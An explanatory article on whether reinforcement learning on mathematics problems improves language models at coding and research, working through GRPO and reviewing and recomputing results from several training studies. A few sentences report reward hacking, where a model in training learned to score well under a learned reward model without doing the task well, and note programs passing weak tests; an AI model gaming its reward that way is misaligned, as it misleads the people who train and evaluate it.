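# Does reinforcement learning on mathematics carry over to coding and research?

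## What is mathematics-trained reinforcement learning, and what would it mean for it to transfer?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a short program checks each one, and training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers apply RLVR after a model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of web pages and books. According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it has become the dominant way to produce "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer.

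Mathematics is the usual source of problems because a program can check a numerical answer almost instantly. Developers hope that practice on mathematics will also make a model better at writing software and analysing evidence, and perhaps even at doing research. Hardly any build these systems to win mathematics contests. Transfer is a change in performance on one kind of task that comes from training on another kind. It is easiest to isolate in math-only RL, meaning RLVR in which every training problem is mathematical. Transfer is measured against the starting model, which is the model as it stood just before that training began, whether raw or already tuned in other ways.

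### One training step

Suppose a model is asked for the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13, and the stored correct answer is 9. The model writes eight solutions, which differ because it picks each token (a word or a piece of one) partly at random. Each solution must put its final answer in an agreed place, such as a box, so that a program can compare it with the 9. If two solutions end in 9, those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning can still earn a 1.

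Eight attempts per question is a realistic number. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) used eight in *Can One Domain Help Others?* when they trained a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on mathematics. The Chinese company DeepSeek used sixteen for the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report that drew wide attention to the method.

The rewards now have to become a change in the model. The usual recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group. It takes the attempt's reward, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage:

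$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

With two correct attempts out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. (The published formula does not specify whether the standard deviation divides by eight or by seven. Dividing by seven gives +1.62 and −0.54, which changes nothing important.)

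Training then raises the probability of every token in the two correct solutions and lowers the probability of every token in the six wrong ones. Since all the tokens in an attempt share one advantage, a mistake in a correct solution becomes more likely and a good idea in a wrong one becomes less likely. These errors average out only over many attempts. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning with no imitation stage first, using 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, for a total of roughly 5.3 million attempts. Two limits keep the individual steps modest. One caps how much an update can gain by shifting the probability of an attempt, and the other penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy.

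Rarer outcomes get larger advantages, whether positive or negative. If only one attempt in eight is right, its advantage is +2.65. If seven are right, each of them gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the starting model has to solve a problem at least occasionally before it can improve on it. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* similarly notes that rewards are scarcest when a model has not met a domain or style of reasoning before.

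RLVR and GRPO often appear together, but RLVR concerns where the reward comes from, while GRPO concerns how the reward is used to update the model. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the established procedure, a second model that has learned human preferences supplies the reward. *Tulu 3* replaced that second model with a function that checks the answer. It gave 10 points for a correct answer and used PPO, an older algorithm that needs an extra network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict rewards. By contrast, Shao and colleagues used GRPO, which doesn't need that extra network, with 64 attempts per question and a learned reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* combined GRPO with rule-based checks, and by the time of *DéjàQ* (2026) the reward of 0 or 1 had become part of the standard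 definition of RLVR.

### Training by imitation

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), by contrast, the developer gives the model a problem with a finished solution and trains it to reproduce that solution token by token. Training raises the probability of every token in the solution with equal weight. It doesn't use the model's own attempts, so it never penalizes a wrong one. According to *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), SFT ties the model to one given solution path, while RLVR lets it explore several and reinforces those that reach the correct answer.

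SFT is called distillation when a stronger model writes the example solutions. DeepSeek released several smaller models made this way. In practice, developers combine SFT with RL. The recipe for DeepSeek's main model, DeepSeek-R1, includes a stage in which a partly trained version writes several solutions to each problem, a filter keeps the correct and readable ones, and the model is then trained to imitate the roughly 600,000 that remain. This stage is SFT, even though an answer check helps select the solutions. So when a developer announces a model "trained with RL on mathematics", a gain on coding may come partly from either SFT or RL, and an experiment on transfer has to separate their effects.

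DeepSeek's researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero because they suspected that human solutions would limit what the model could discover. They argued that these solutions often leave out the steps where the solver stops to reflect or check.

### Why mathematics

Mathematics problems are short, averaging 122 tokens in DeepSeek's training set, and their meaning is rarely in doubt. They are also plentiful. DeepSeek used 26,000 exam and competition questions, Shao and colleagues used about 144,000, and Li and colleagues sampled from a public collection of 40,300.

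Checking a mathematical answer takes almost no computation, but checking even a simple program takes more. To train on code, Li and colleagues had to run every program the model wrote in an isolated environment with a 30-second limit. A fixed rule is also harder to fool than a learned reward model. DeepSeek kept reward models out of its reasoning tasks after observing that, over a long run, the model in training found ways to score well without doing the task well, a failure called reward hacking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats freedom from this kind of error as the method's key advantage. The remaining danger, it says, is that a solution can pass the check without being correct, as when weak tests fail to catch a faulty program.

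In this literature, "mathematics" mostly means exam and contest questions that end in a number or an expression, because the check covers only the final answer. Such questions are quite different from mathematicians' usual work. DeepSeek left proofs out of its training set because their correctness is hard to determine. Programs such as Lean can verify a whole proof, but only if it is written in a formal language.

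### A ladder of tasks

The tasks that people hope to improve stand at different distances from those contest questions, and the automatic check gets weaker with the distance.

Contest programming is the closest to mathematics. A contest problem is short and self-contained, and hidden tests decide whether the program is correct and fast enough. The result is only as reliable as those tests, which take work to write well. DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two contest sites that do not publish their original test cases. It had an earlier model write programs to generate test inputs, then used known-correct submissions to discard invalid cases and kept the cases that caught known-wrong submissions.

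Software engineering means changing real projects with many files, usually through a long series of actions. A model that works this way, using tools such as a terminal and an editor, is called an agent. Unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for their code, can show whether a bug has been fixed, but not whether another programmer could maintain the result. DeepSeek had 8,000 bug-fixing problems, each with an issue report from the code-hosting site GitHub, the faulty code and the tests it failed. DeepSeek's researchers said they had not used large-scale reinforcement learning much on software engineering because evaluation took so long, and they conceded that DeepSeek-R1 was not hugely better at it than the company's previous model.

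Long tasks also make training harder, because a single reward at the end gives little information about which of the many actions earned it. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking individual actions, but its method relies on tasks where an algorithm can already determine the right move. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) points out that earlier methods of assigning credit rely on near-identical attempts or on tree search, a setting far from software engineering.

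Science and professional questions can be checked automatically only in exam form. DeepSeek trained on 22,000 multiple-choice questions, almost half of them chemistry, with a reward of 1 for the right option. Each question had four to eight options, so a random guess earns the reward between one time in eight and one time in four. On a contest problem whose answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, a random guess would earn it one time in a thousand. A lawyer's letter to a client or a doctor's plan for a patient with three illnesses has no answer key.

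A checking program cannot score open-ended analysis, such as a report on a market or a reading of conflicting evidence, because it has no correct answer to compare against. *SARL* (2026) calls this dependence on objective answers a "bottleneck of verifiability". The common substitute is a judge reward, in which another model scores the answer, often against a written list of criteria (a rubric). DeepSeek took a similar approach to general requests such as creative writing. It trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that another model had ranked. Because longer exposure risked reward hacking, it used the reward model's scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage, far fewer than the 10,400 steps used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

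Research is the furthest from mathematics. A program can check that an experiment ran, that a benchmark score went up or that a formal proof holds, but not whether the question was worth asking, which people may need years to find out. Researchers disagree about whether progress on checkable tasks will also make models better at choosing worthwhile questions.

Five tests come up again and again in the evidence, and each belongs to one of the lower rungs.

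| Test | What it contains | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | Problems from a yearly American contest for strong school students | The exact whole number |
| MATH500 | 500 competition problems from a larger collection, on the whole easier than AIME | The exact final answer |
| LiveCodeBench | Contest programming problems with publication dates, so that testers can pick recent ones | The program passes hidden tests |
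| SWE-bench | Real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects; "Verified" is a subset that people have screened | The changed project passes its tests |
| GPQA | Graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry; "Diamond" is a harder subset | The right option out of four |

### What transfer would look like

The question is whether training on mathematics improves performance on the higher rungs, and by how much compared with training on them directly. A three-point gain on a coding test is impressive if direct training on code yields four points, and trivial if it yields thirty. Towards the top of the ladder, tasks have no check, so there is no direct RLVR to compare with, and the method could help only through transfer from lower rungs.

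The best-known results don't show whether reinforcement learning on mathematics carries over to coding and research. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account, reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME over its training. The same model scored 50.0% on LiveCodeBench and 43.2% on SWE-bench Verified, but its training mix also contained coding problems, so these scores don't show that training on mathematics improved its coding.

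Li and colleagues ran the cleaner experiment on a small scale, training Qwen2.5-7B only on 10,000 mathematics problems. Its score on MATH500 rose from 56.4% to 76.0%, and its average on two sets of logic puzzles rose from 9.1% to 24.1%. Its average on two tests of basic programming, HumanEval and MBPP, fell from 67.5% to 60.6%. The developers of Tulu 3 similarly found that RLVR raised scores on the skill they trained but did not reliably raise the average across all their tests.

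The average coding score combines opposite results on two tests. On HumanEval, the mathematics-trained model improved from 70.1% to 82.0%, slightly above the 80.5% reached by the same starting model when Li and colleagues trained it on code. On MBPP, the mathematics-trained model fell from 64.8% to 39.2%, while the code-trained one rose to 67.4%. Both tests involve writing short Python functions, so distance from mathematics is unlikely to explain the difference.

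## How is transfer measured, and how can the measurements mislead?

Li and colleagues got opposite results from two short Python tests of one mathematics-trained model. Any claim about transfer therefore depends on which tests a researcher picks and how they combine the scores. A larger experiment shows how much those choices can affect the conclusion. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of one model on the same mathematics problems and scored them on twelve tests, eight of them outside mathematics.

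### One model, three copies

Huan and colleagues started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model from Alibaba. They collected 47,000 mathematics problems, taking the easier ones from the DeepScaleR collection and the harder ones from SimpleRL.

One copy learned through RLVR, using GRPO with 16 attempts per problem. Training ran for 140 steps of 512 problems each, or about one and a half passes through the collection and 1.1 million attempts in total.

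The other two copies learned by SFT, also for one and a half passes. They imitated a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, using only its solutions that ended in the right answer. For one copy, Qwen3-32B wrote a long reasoning trace before each answer, often reconsidering and checking its work. For the other, it skipped the trace and answered directly.

Huan and colleagues sorted the tests into three groups. Besides the tests in the earlier table, they used OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics), ACPBench (multiple-choice questions about planning a sequence of actions) and HeadQA (questions from certification exams for healthcare specialists). The four tests in their "non-reasoning" group are CoQA (conversational questions about a passage), MC-TACO (common sense about time), IFEval (following explicit instructions) and HaluEval (telling facts from invented statements). All scores are percentages.

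| Group | Test | Before | After RL | After SFT, long traces | After SFT, direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| Mathematics | AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 |
| Mathematics | MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| Mathematics | OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| Other reasoning | GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
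| Other reasoning | LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| Other reasoning | ACPBench | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| Other reasoning | HeadQA | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| Non-reasoning | CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| Non-reasoning | MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| Non-reasoning | IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| Non-reasoning | HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

RL and SFT with long traces improved the model's AIME score about equally, but they had opposite effects on coding. On LiveCodeBench, the RL copy rose from 29.7% to 40.6%, while the copy trained on long traces fell to 21.9%. Huan and colleagues highlight RL's 17.1-point lead over the better SFT copy on this test. Only 10.9 of those points are an improvement on the starting model. The other 6.2 are points that the better SFT copy lost, so the 10.9-point gain is the better measure of whether mathematics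 training helps coding.

### The Transferability Index

To sum up each copy in one number, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. For every test, they take the gain and divide it by the starting score, which gives a relative gain. They average the relative gains within each group, then divide the average outside mathematics by the average in mathematics:

$$\mathrm{TI} = \frac{\text{average relative gain on the other tests}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics}} \times 100$$

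An index of 100 means the model's relative improvement was as large elsewhere as in mathematics. Zero means no transfer, and a negative value means performance elsewhere got worse.

For the RL copy, the relative gains in mathematics are 328% and 309% on the two AIME contests, 45% on MATH500 and 21% on OlympiadBench, averaging 176%. On the other reasoning tests, they are 35% on GPQA, 37% on LiveCodeBench, 511% on ACPBench and 7% on HeadQA, averaging 148%. Dividing 148 by 176 gives an index of about 84, but the October 2025 version of the paper gives 79.6. For the SFT copy, which was trained on long traces, the same calculation gives about 86, but the paper gives 68.6. The recalculated indices put the SFT copy very slightly ahead of the RL copy, while the printed ones put it eleven points behind.

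The formula is unlikely to explain the mismatch, because it reproduces the printed index for the third copy, 741.5, and the indices for all three copies on the non-reasoning tests. The paper also wrongly gives the RL copy a mean of 60.0% on the other reasoning tests, when its four scores average 51.0%. RL's reported average lead over the better SFT score on each test, 5.1 points, fits a mean of 51.0%, not 60.0%.

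One test matters far more than these slips. ACPBench accounts for 87% of the RL copy's total relative gain on the other reasoning tests. Leaving it out changes the results completely:

| Copy | Index as printed | Recomputed from the scores | Recomputed without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 79.6 | 83.9 | 15.0 |
| SFT, long traces | 68.6 | 85.7 | −0.5 |
| SFT, direct answers | 741.5 | 741.5 | −24.9 |

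Without the planning test, RL still outperforms SFT, as Huan and colleagues maintain, but the amount of transfer is much smaller. The relative gain on science, coding and medical questions is about 26%, which is useful but far below the 176% gain in mathematics. CoQA has a similar effect on the non-reasoning group, where removing it lowers RL's index from 29.3 to about 5.

The version published at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, keeps the title *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and the finding that RL transfers better than SFT. But its abstract attributes this to on-policy training, which is training on text the model itself has written, and says this matters whether the training signal comes from RL or supervised learning. The 2025 version attributed the difference to RL itself, based partly on an analysis of the models' internal representations. The recomputed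 figures here apply to the 2025 scores.

### Weak starting scores and small denominators

A relative gain can be large just because the starting score is close to zero. Huan and colleagues also scored more than 20 models that other groups had released. One of these, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, went from 0.4% to 0.6% on LiveCodeBench after RL on mathematics, a relative gain of 50%. The RL copy of Qwen3-14B went from 29.7% to 40.6%, a relative gain of only 37%. But Qwen3-14B gained 10.9 percentage points and the smaller model gained 0.2, so Qwen3-14B's improvement matters more to someone choosing a coding assistant.

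The extreme case is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 0.3% to 15.4% on ACPBench after RL on mathematics, a relative gain of more than 5,000%. Its published index on the other reasoning tests is 88.5, but recalculating it from the published scores gives about 1,865. That figure leaves out both AIME contests, because the model scored zero on them before training and its relative gain is therefore undefined.

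The index can also mislead when its denominator, the gain in mathematics, is very small or negative. The SFT copy trained on direct answers has by far the highest index in the controlled experiment, 741.5, but it also learned the least mathematics. Its average mathematics score rose by less than five points, so the index is large because it divides a modest number by a very small one. A negative denominator would flip the sign, so a model that got worse at mathematics and at everything else would have a positive index.

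Even the RL copy's denominator is sensitive to small changes in the starting model's scores. About 90% of the copy's average relative gain in mathematics comes from the two AIME contests, which have 30 problems each. If the starting model had solved one more problem on each contest, the RL copy's index would have been 116 instead of 84, with no change in its scores after training or in any of its coding or science results.

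### Answer format and prompts

The starting score of 10.7% on ACPBench is suspiciously low. The questions are multiple choice, and random guessing would score higher on average if each question had nine or fewer options. Older raw models in the same family also scored higher, with 26.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, 30.2% for Qwen2.5-14B and 42.1% for Qwen2.5-32B. After training, all three copies of Qwen3-14B scored between 65% and 70%, including the SFT copy, which had improved by only three points on the 2024 AIME.

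Most likely, the raw model often failed to put its choice where the scoring program looked for it, and any of the three kinds of training fixed this. Learning to finish with a readable answer is a real improvement, but it has little to do with mathematical reasoning. The raw Llama model has the same symptom on GPQA, where it scored 2.4% on four-option questions that random guessing would get right about 25% of the time.

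Format can also make a model look worse than it is. The copy trained on long traces scored 2.3% on HaluEval, a test of telling true from false on which random guessing would score far higher. The copy could probably still recognize facts, but deliberated at length and gave no answer in the expected form. In one example, Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email and told the model to repeat the request word for word before anything else. The RL copy did so and then wrote the email. The SFT copy began by thinking aloud, repeated itself for more than 3,000 tokens and never produced the email.

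A user would be right to call that a failure, but the problem is how the model responds, and a different prompt might fix it. Prompts can change scores a lot. Alibaba's own tuned version of Qwen3-14B has a thinking mode that the tester turns on or off with a marker in the prompt. With thinking off, the model scored 70.7% on HaluEval, 90.5% on IFEval and 51.8% on LiveCodeBench. With thinking on, it scored 5.5%, 42.9% and 81.0%. The 29-point gain on LiveCodeBench required no further training and is nearly three times the gain from RL on mathematics.

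Testers can reduce the effect of answer format on scores by including solved examples in the starting model's prompt and running every copy of the model under more than one prompt. They can also publish the number of answers the scoring program could not read beside the score. Some of the LiveCodeBench gain may also be due to format, although a model that already solves 29.7% of the problems can clearly submit a program in the required format.

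### What the starting model already knew

Before its mathematics training begins, a model has usually been trained on a great deal of computer code, and some models have been further tuned on it. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model scored 7.8% on LiveCodeBench, while Alibaba's tuned version scored 32.9%.

The starting model's background seems to matter a good deal for what mathematics training can do. The SimpleRL project trained several models by RL on mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.2% to 0.5%, Qwen2.5 7B from 7.8% to 14.7%, and Qwen2.5 14B from 15.3% to 37.9%. A researcher who tested only the Llama model would have concluded that nothing transfers, while one who tested only Qwen2.5 14B would have concluded that transfer is strong. Qwen2.5 14B also fell from 49.2% to 39.1% on GPQA, and its published index of 59.9 is an average that includes both the gain and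 the loss.

Differences between starting models also weaken Huan and colleagues' comparison of released models, which they present as evidence that RL transfers better than SFT. All five RL models in their main comparison started from raw models, while seven of the nine SFT models started from versions that developers had already tuned to follow instructions, which left more room for their scores to fall. For example, two 7-billion-parameter models finished with nearly the same score on IFEval: 47.7% for OpenThinker2, which was trained by SFT, and 48.4% for SimpleRL's model. But OpenThinker2 had started at 80.0% and the SimpleRL model at 47.4%, so the first counts as a 40% loss and the second as a 2% gain.

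The comparison of released models also includes training on subjects other than mathematics. General-Reasoner, the RL model with the highest index (262.9), had trained on 232,000 examples that included chemistry and business questions. RL did not always protect other skills, since another RL model, DAPO-Qwen-32B, fell from 83.8% to 59.8% on IFEval. The controlled experiment deserves much more weight than the comparison because it avoids most of these flaws. Its three copies share a starting model and used the same set of problems.

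Starting models may also have seen the test questions. MATH500 comes from a collection published in 2021, and the AIME problems and their solutions are widely available online. If a model has read a question with its answer, training can raise its score by making it better at recalling the answer. A simple check for this is to give the model the first half of a question and see whether it writes the second half word for word. Memorized mathematics answers shrink the measured gain in mathematics if the model could already recite them before training, and enlarge it if training made the model recall them. Memorized coding answers distort the measured gain in coding in the same two ways, so contamination can raise or lower the transfer ratio.

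LiveCodeBench's publication dates guard against contamination only when the problems are newer than the model's training data. Huan and colleagues used the second version of the test, whose problems all predate the release of Qwen3 in April 2025.

### Small tests, single runs and early stopping

With only thirty AIME problems, a model whose true success rate is 38% has a standard error of about 9 points from the choice of problems alone. Huan and colleagues averaged ten attempts at each problem, which reduces the randomness from the model's answers but not from the choice of problems. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so RL's 1.8-point lead over the long-trace SFT copy amounts to three or four questions and could easily be chance.

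The coding gain is better supported. LiveCodeBench's second version has 511 problems, and the 10.9-point rise is more than three times the standard error of the difference. But that standard error accounts only for the variation from which questions were chosen. Huan and colleagues report results for a single RL-trained model, saved at step 140, and a second run from the same starting point might have scored differently. For OlympiadBench, ACPBench, HeadQA, CoQA, HaluEval and IFEval, they also took only one answer per question.

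Measured transfer also depends on how long the model trains. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that when models learn from long written reasoning, their performance in other fields first drops, then recovers and improves as training continues, so testing too early can make a model look worse than it would with more training. Huan and colleagues gave their SFT copies one and a half passes to match the RL run. This is a fair way to equalize the number of problems, but it may have been too little training to show what SFT can do. The copy's drop on LiveCodeBench from 29.7% to 21.9% could be lasting damage or a temporary dip, and one checkpoint isn't enough to tell which.

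### The share of the gain recovered

A more useful measure than the index is the share of the gain recovered, which sets mathematics training against direct training:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{score after training on mathematics} - \text{starting score}}{\text{score after training on the task itself} - \text{starting score}}$$

If direct training on code raises a model's score on a coding test from 30% to 60%, and mathematics training raises it from 30% to 45%, mathematics training produces half the gain of direct training. Both gains are in percentage points on the same test, so a low starting score doesn't inflate this share as it does a relative gain. The calculation doesn't use the model's mathematics scores.

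Comparing transfer with direct training takes more data than the Transferability Index does. A researcher has to train at least two copies of the same starting model, one on mathematics and one on the target task, using the same method and either the same budget or enough steps for both to level off. Both copies and the starting model then have to take the same test with the same prompt, preferably over several training runs. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) roughly follows this design. It trained models on single domains, tested each across several, and found that gains were substantial on tasks similar to the training data but could vanish in domains with different patterns of reasoning. Some studies use a significance test on the odds of a right answer, which can establish that a score really changed but not how the change compares with direct training.

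The share is also unreliable when direct training raises the score only slightly, as Li and colleagues' results show. On HumanEval the mathematics-trained model gained 11.9 points and the code-trained one 10.4, so the share is 114%. On MBPP the mathematics-trained model lost 25.6 points and the code-trained one gained only 2.6, so the share is −985%, and only the sign of that figure is meaningful. Averaging the point gains over both tests before dividing gives about −105%, which is easier to interpret but still rests on a direct gain of just 6.5 points. It makes sense to calculate a share only where direct training gained clearly more than the test's margin of error, and to print both gains beside it.

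The share can also overstate transfer from mathematics training when part of the gain comes from learning the answer format. Suppose direct training on planning questions raised Qwen3-14B-Base from 10.7% to 80% on ACPBench. The mathematics-trained copy, at 65.4%, would then have made 79% of that gain. Now suppose a few solved examples in the prompt would have raised the base model to 55% without further training. Measured from 55%, the share would be 42%. The first share is higher because both copies learned the answer format, and including that common gain pushes the ratio towards 100%. The starting model therefore needs solved examples in its prompt before anyone calculates a share.

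Huan and colleagues trained no copy directly on code, so we can't tell what share of the gain from such training their 10.9-point gain on LiveCodeBench represents. Alibaba's tuned Qwen3-14B gives a rough sense of scale. It reached 81.0% with thinking on, 51.3 points above the raw model, and the gain from mathematics is about a fifth of that. Alibaba used far broader training data, though, so this doesn't replace a proper comparison. The project's Hugging Face page, *Reasoning Transfer*, lists three of its trained models for download, so another team could rerun the tests with better prompts and would mainly need to add a copy trained on code.

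## Does math-only training improve contest programming?

Huan and colleagues had no code-trained copy to set beside their mathematics-trained one. Mistral, a French AI company, trained a 24-billion-parameter model both ways.

### One starting model, two kinds of problem

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, describes two RLVR runs from the same starting model, one using only mathematics problems and the other only contest programming problems. Mistral tested both resulting models on mathematics and on code.

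| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.2 | 22.7 |
| After mathematics only | 62.5 | 38.3 |
| After code only | 49.7 | 42.7 |

Mathematics training added 15.6 points on the coding test and code training added 20.0, so mathematics training produced 78% as much gain as direct training. On AIME, code training added 17.5 points and mathematics training added 30.3, a share of 58%. These shares are much more reliable than those from Li and colleagues' data because direct training produced large gains on both tests. The AIME share is the less reliable of the two because the test has only 30 problems, so one more or one fewer solved by the code-trained model would move the share by about 11 percentage points.

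The 78% may be too high, because the code run may have stopped before the model reached its best score. Mistral doesn't say how long either run lasted. Mistral trained another 24-billion-parameter model by RL on mathematics and code together, and it scored 46.4% on the same coding test. If it began from the same starting model, training that includes code can add at least 23.7 points, and the share from mathematics alone drops to 66%.

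Learning the answer layout may also inflate both shares. Mistral gave no reward to an attempt that broke the required layout, 0.1 to one that followed it, and another 0.9 if the answer was right, so both runs rewarded the same layout. Mistral doesn't report how many points the starting model lost through poor layout.

### NVIDIA's two-stage recipe

Chen, Yang and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA found the same effect while trying to save time (*AceReason-Nemotron*, 2025). Their system took 3.9 seconds to check 1,024 mathematics answers but 552 seconds to run and check 1,024 programs, so they trained on mathematics first and code afterwards. Coding scores had risen before the code stage began.

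Chen and colleagues started with two models that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Both could already reason at length. The researchers first trained them on about 49,000 mathematics problems, after discarding any whose wording overlapped with common mathematics tests and any that DeepSeek-R1 could not solve consistently. They raised the maximum length of an attempt in stages, from 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. They then trained the models on 8,520 contest programming problems.

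The tests used two sets of LiveCodeBench problems. The v5 set covers problems published between August 2024 and February 2025, and the v6 set covers the next three months.

| Model | Test | Start | After mathematics | After mathematics, then code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | v5 | 37.6 | 44.4 | 51.8 |
| 7 billion | v6 | 34.1 | 37.6 | 44.1 |
| 14 billion | v5 | 53.1 | 58.6 | 61.1 |
| 14 billion | v6 | 47.9 | 50.9 | 54.9 |

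(Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues give 58.9 for the larger model after mathematics on v5, a gain of 5.8 points.)

Math-only training raised the score in all four comparisons, but the gain on v6 was about half the gain on v5. The v6 problems appeared after DeepSeek had released the distilled models, so the models can't have seen them. Some of the v5 problems are older, so part of the v5 gain could come from better recall. Chance or a different mix of topics could also explain the gap. The v6 set has only about 175 problems, so a 3-point gain is five or six problems.

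Mathematics training accounts for 35% to 69% of the total score increase from both stages, depending on the model and the test. This isn't the share of code training's gain that mathematics training recovers, because the code stage started from a model already trained on mathematics. Chen and colleagues also tried code training without the mathematics stage, and the resulting model scored clearly lower on LiveCodeBench than the one trained on mathematics first.

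DeepCoder-14B, which another team built from the same distilled model by RL on code, allows a rough comparison with direct training. It scored 57.9% on v5 and 50.4% on v6, slightly below NVIDIA's model after RL on mathematics alone, so mathematics gave the larger gain in this comparison. But DeepCoder probably understates what RL on code can achieve, because NVIDIA's own code stage then raised its model three or four points above DeepCoder, and Chen and colleagues found incorrect programs that passed every test in DeepCoder's training data.

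Mathematics training improved performance on every topic in the v5 problems, which Chen and colleagues sorted using human labels where they existed and another model's labels elsewhere. The largest gains came on problems about mathematics, counting and combinatorics. Problems about simulation, text handling and graphs depend more on careful implementation and data structures, and they improved much more in the code stage. Mathematics training seems to help most with working out the algorithm and least with implementing it correctly.

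The paper attributes gains of 14.6 and 17.2 points on AIME 2025 to math-only training, but these match the gains of the finished models, which had also trained on code. Right after the math stages, the gains were 13.5 and 13.2 points.

### Stronger starting models

The distilled models had a lot of room to improve at coding, so the effect might have disappeared if the starting model had been better at it. The same NVIDIA group tested this in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.2 million solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, about 1.0 million of them to coding problems. This model began at 48.8% on v5 and 43.8% on v6, roughly ten points above the earlier 7-billion-parameter model.

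After four stages of mathematics training, the model scored 53.5% and 48.0%, gains of 4.7 and 4.2 points. Almost none of the gains came from the first stage, where the model had to learn to answer within 8,000 tokens. Most came from the second, when the limit doubled to 16,000.

The size of the gain depended on how the final stage of training treated attempts that ran into the length limit. The 53.5% and 48.0% come from marking those attempts wrong. When Liu and colleagues left them out instead, the scores were 52.0% and 45.1%, and the gain on v6 shrank from 4.2 points to 1.3. This threefold difference from one setting suggests that a single run can't establish the size of the transfer, even if the direction is reliable.

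Liu and colleagues also started mathematics training from a weaker model of their own. The weaker model gained more, narrowing the gap between the two on v5 from 5.5 points to 1.6 after the third stage. They then gave the models many attempts at each coding problem and counted it as solved if any attempt worked. The mathematics-trained models still beat their starting models with up to 128 attempts.

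Other groups' math-only models of this size did not all improve. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B scored 43.6% on v5 according to its developers, and AReaL-boba-RL-7B scored 34.3% when NVIDIA tested it. Such projects often start from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, which scores 37.6%. If these two did, Skywork's model gained six points and AReaL's lost about three, although both had improved on AIME.

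### When mathematics training lowered coding scores

Li and colleagues found that the coding average of their 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fell by about seven points after training on contest mathematics. They also trained copies of the model on Countdown, a number puzzle in which the player reaches a target by arithmetic, using each given number exactly once. This training lowered the coding average from 67.5% to 29.6%.

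They repeated the training with Alibaba's tuned version of the same model, which had already learned to follow instructions.

| Training | Raw model, HumanEval | Raw model, MBPP | Tuned model, HumanEval | Tuned model, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 64.8 | 82.9 | 62.8 |
| Contest mathematics | 82.0 | 39.2 | 78.1 | 53.6 |
| Countdown | 23.8 | 35.4 | 79.9 | 61.2 |
| Both | 66.5 | 62.0 | 80.5 | 54.4 |

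Li and colleagues concluded that mathematics training helps with logic puzzles but often harms coding, perhaps because the two require different kinds of reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with the results from Mistral and NVIDIA. At least four differences might explain the conflict: the answer format, the starting model, the narrowness of the training problems and the choice of tests.

### Why the scores fell

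Li and colleagues' own data point strongly to answer format. They trained a copy of the raw model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They then tested it with three prompt templates (the standard text placed around each question). On MBPP it scored 3.0% with a plain template, 51.8% with the template from training and 64.4% with Alibaba's usual one. Changing only the prompt moved its MBPP score by 61 points, while its HumanEval score stayed between 60% and 64%.

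Another copy, trained on mathematics and puzzles together, scored 25.0% on HumanEval and 64.8% on MBPP. Training on contest mathematics had instead produced a high HumanEval score and a low MBPP score. A model that had forgotten how to write short Python functions should do badly on both.

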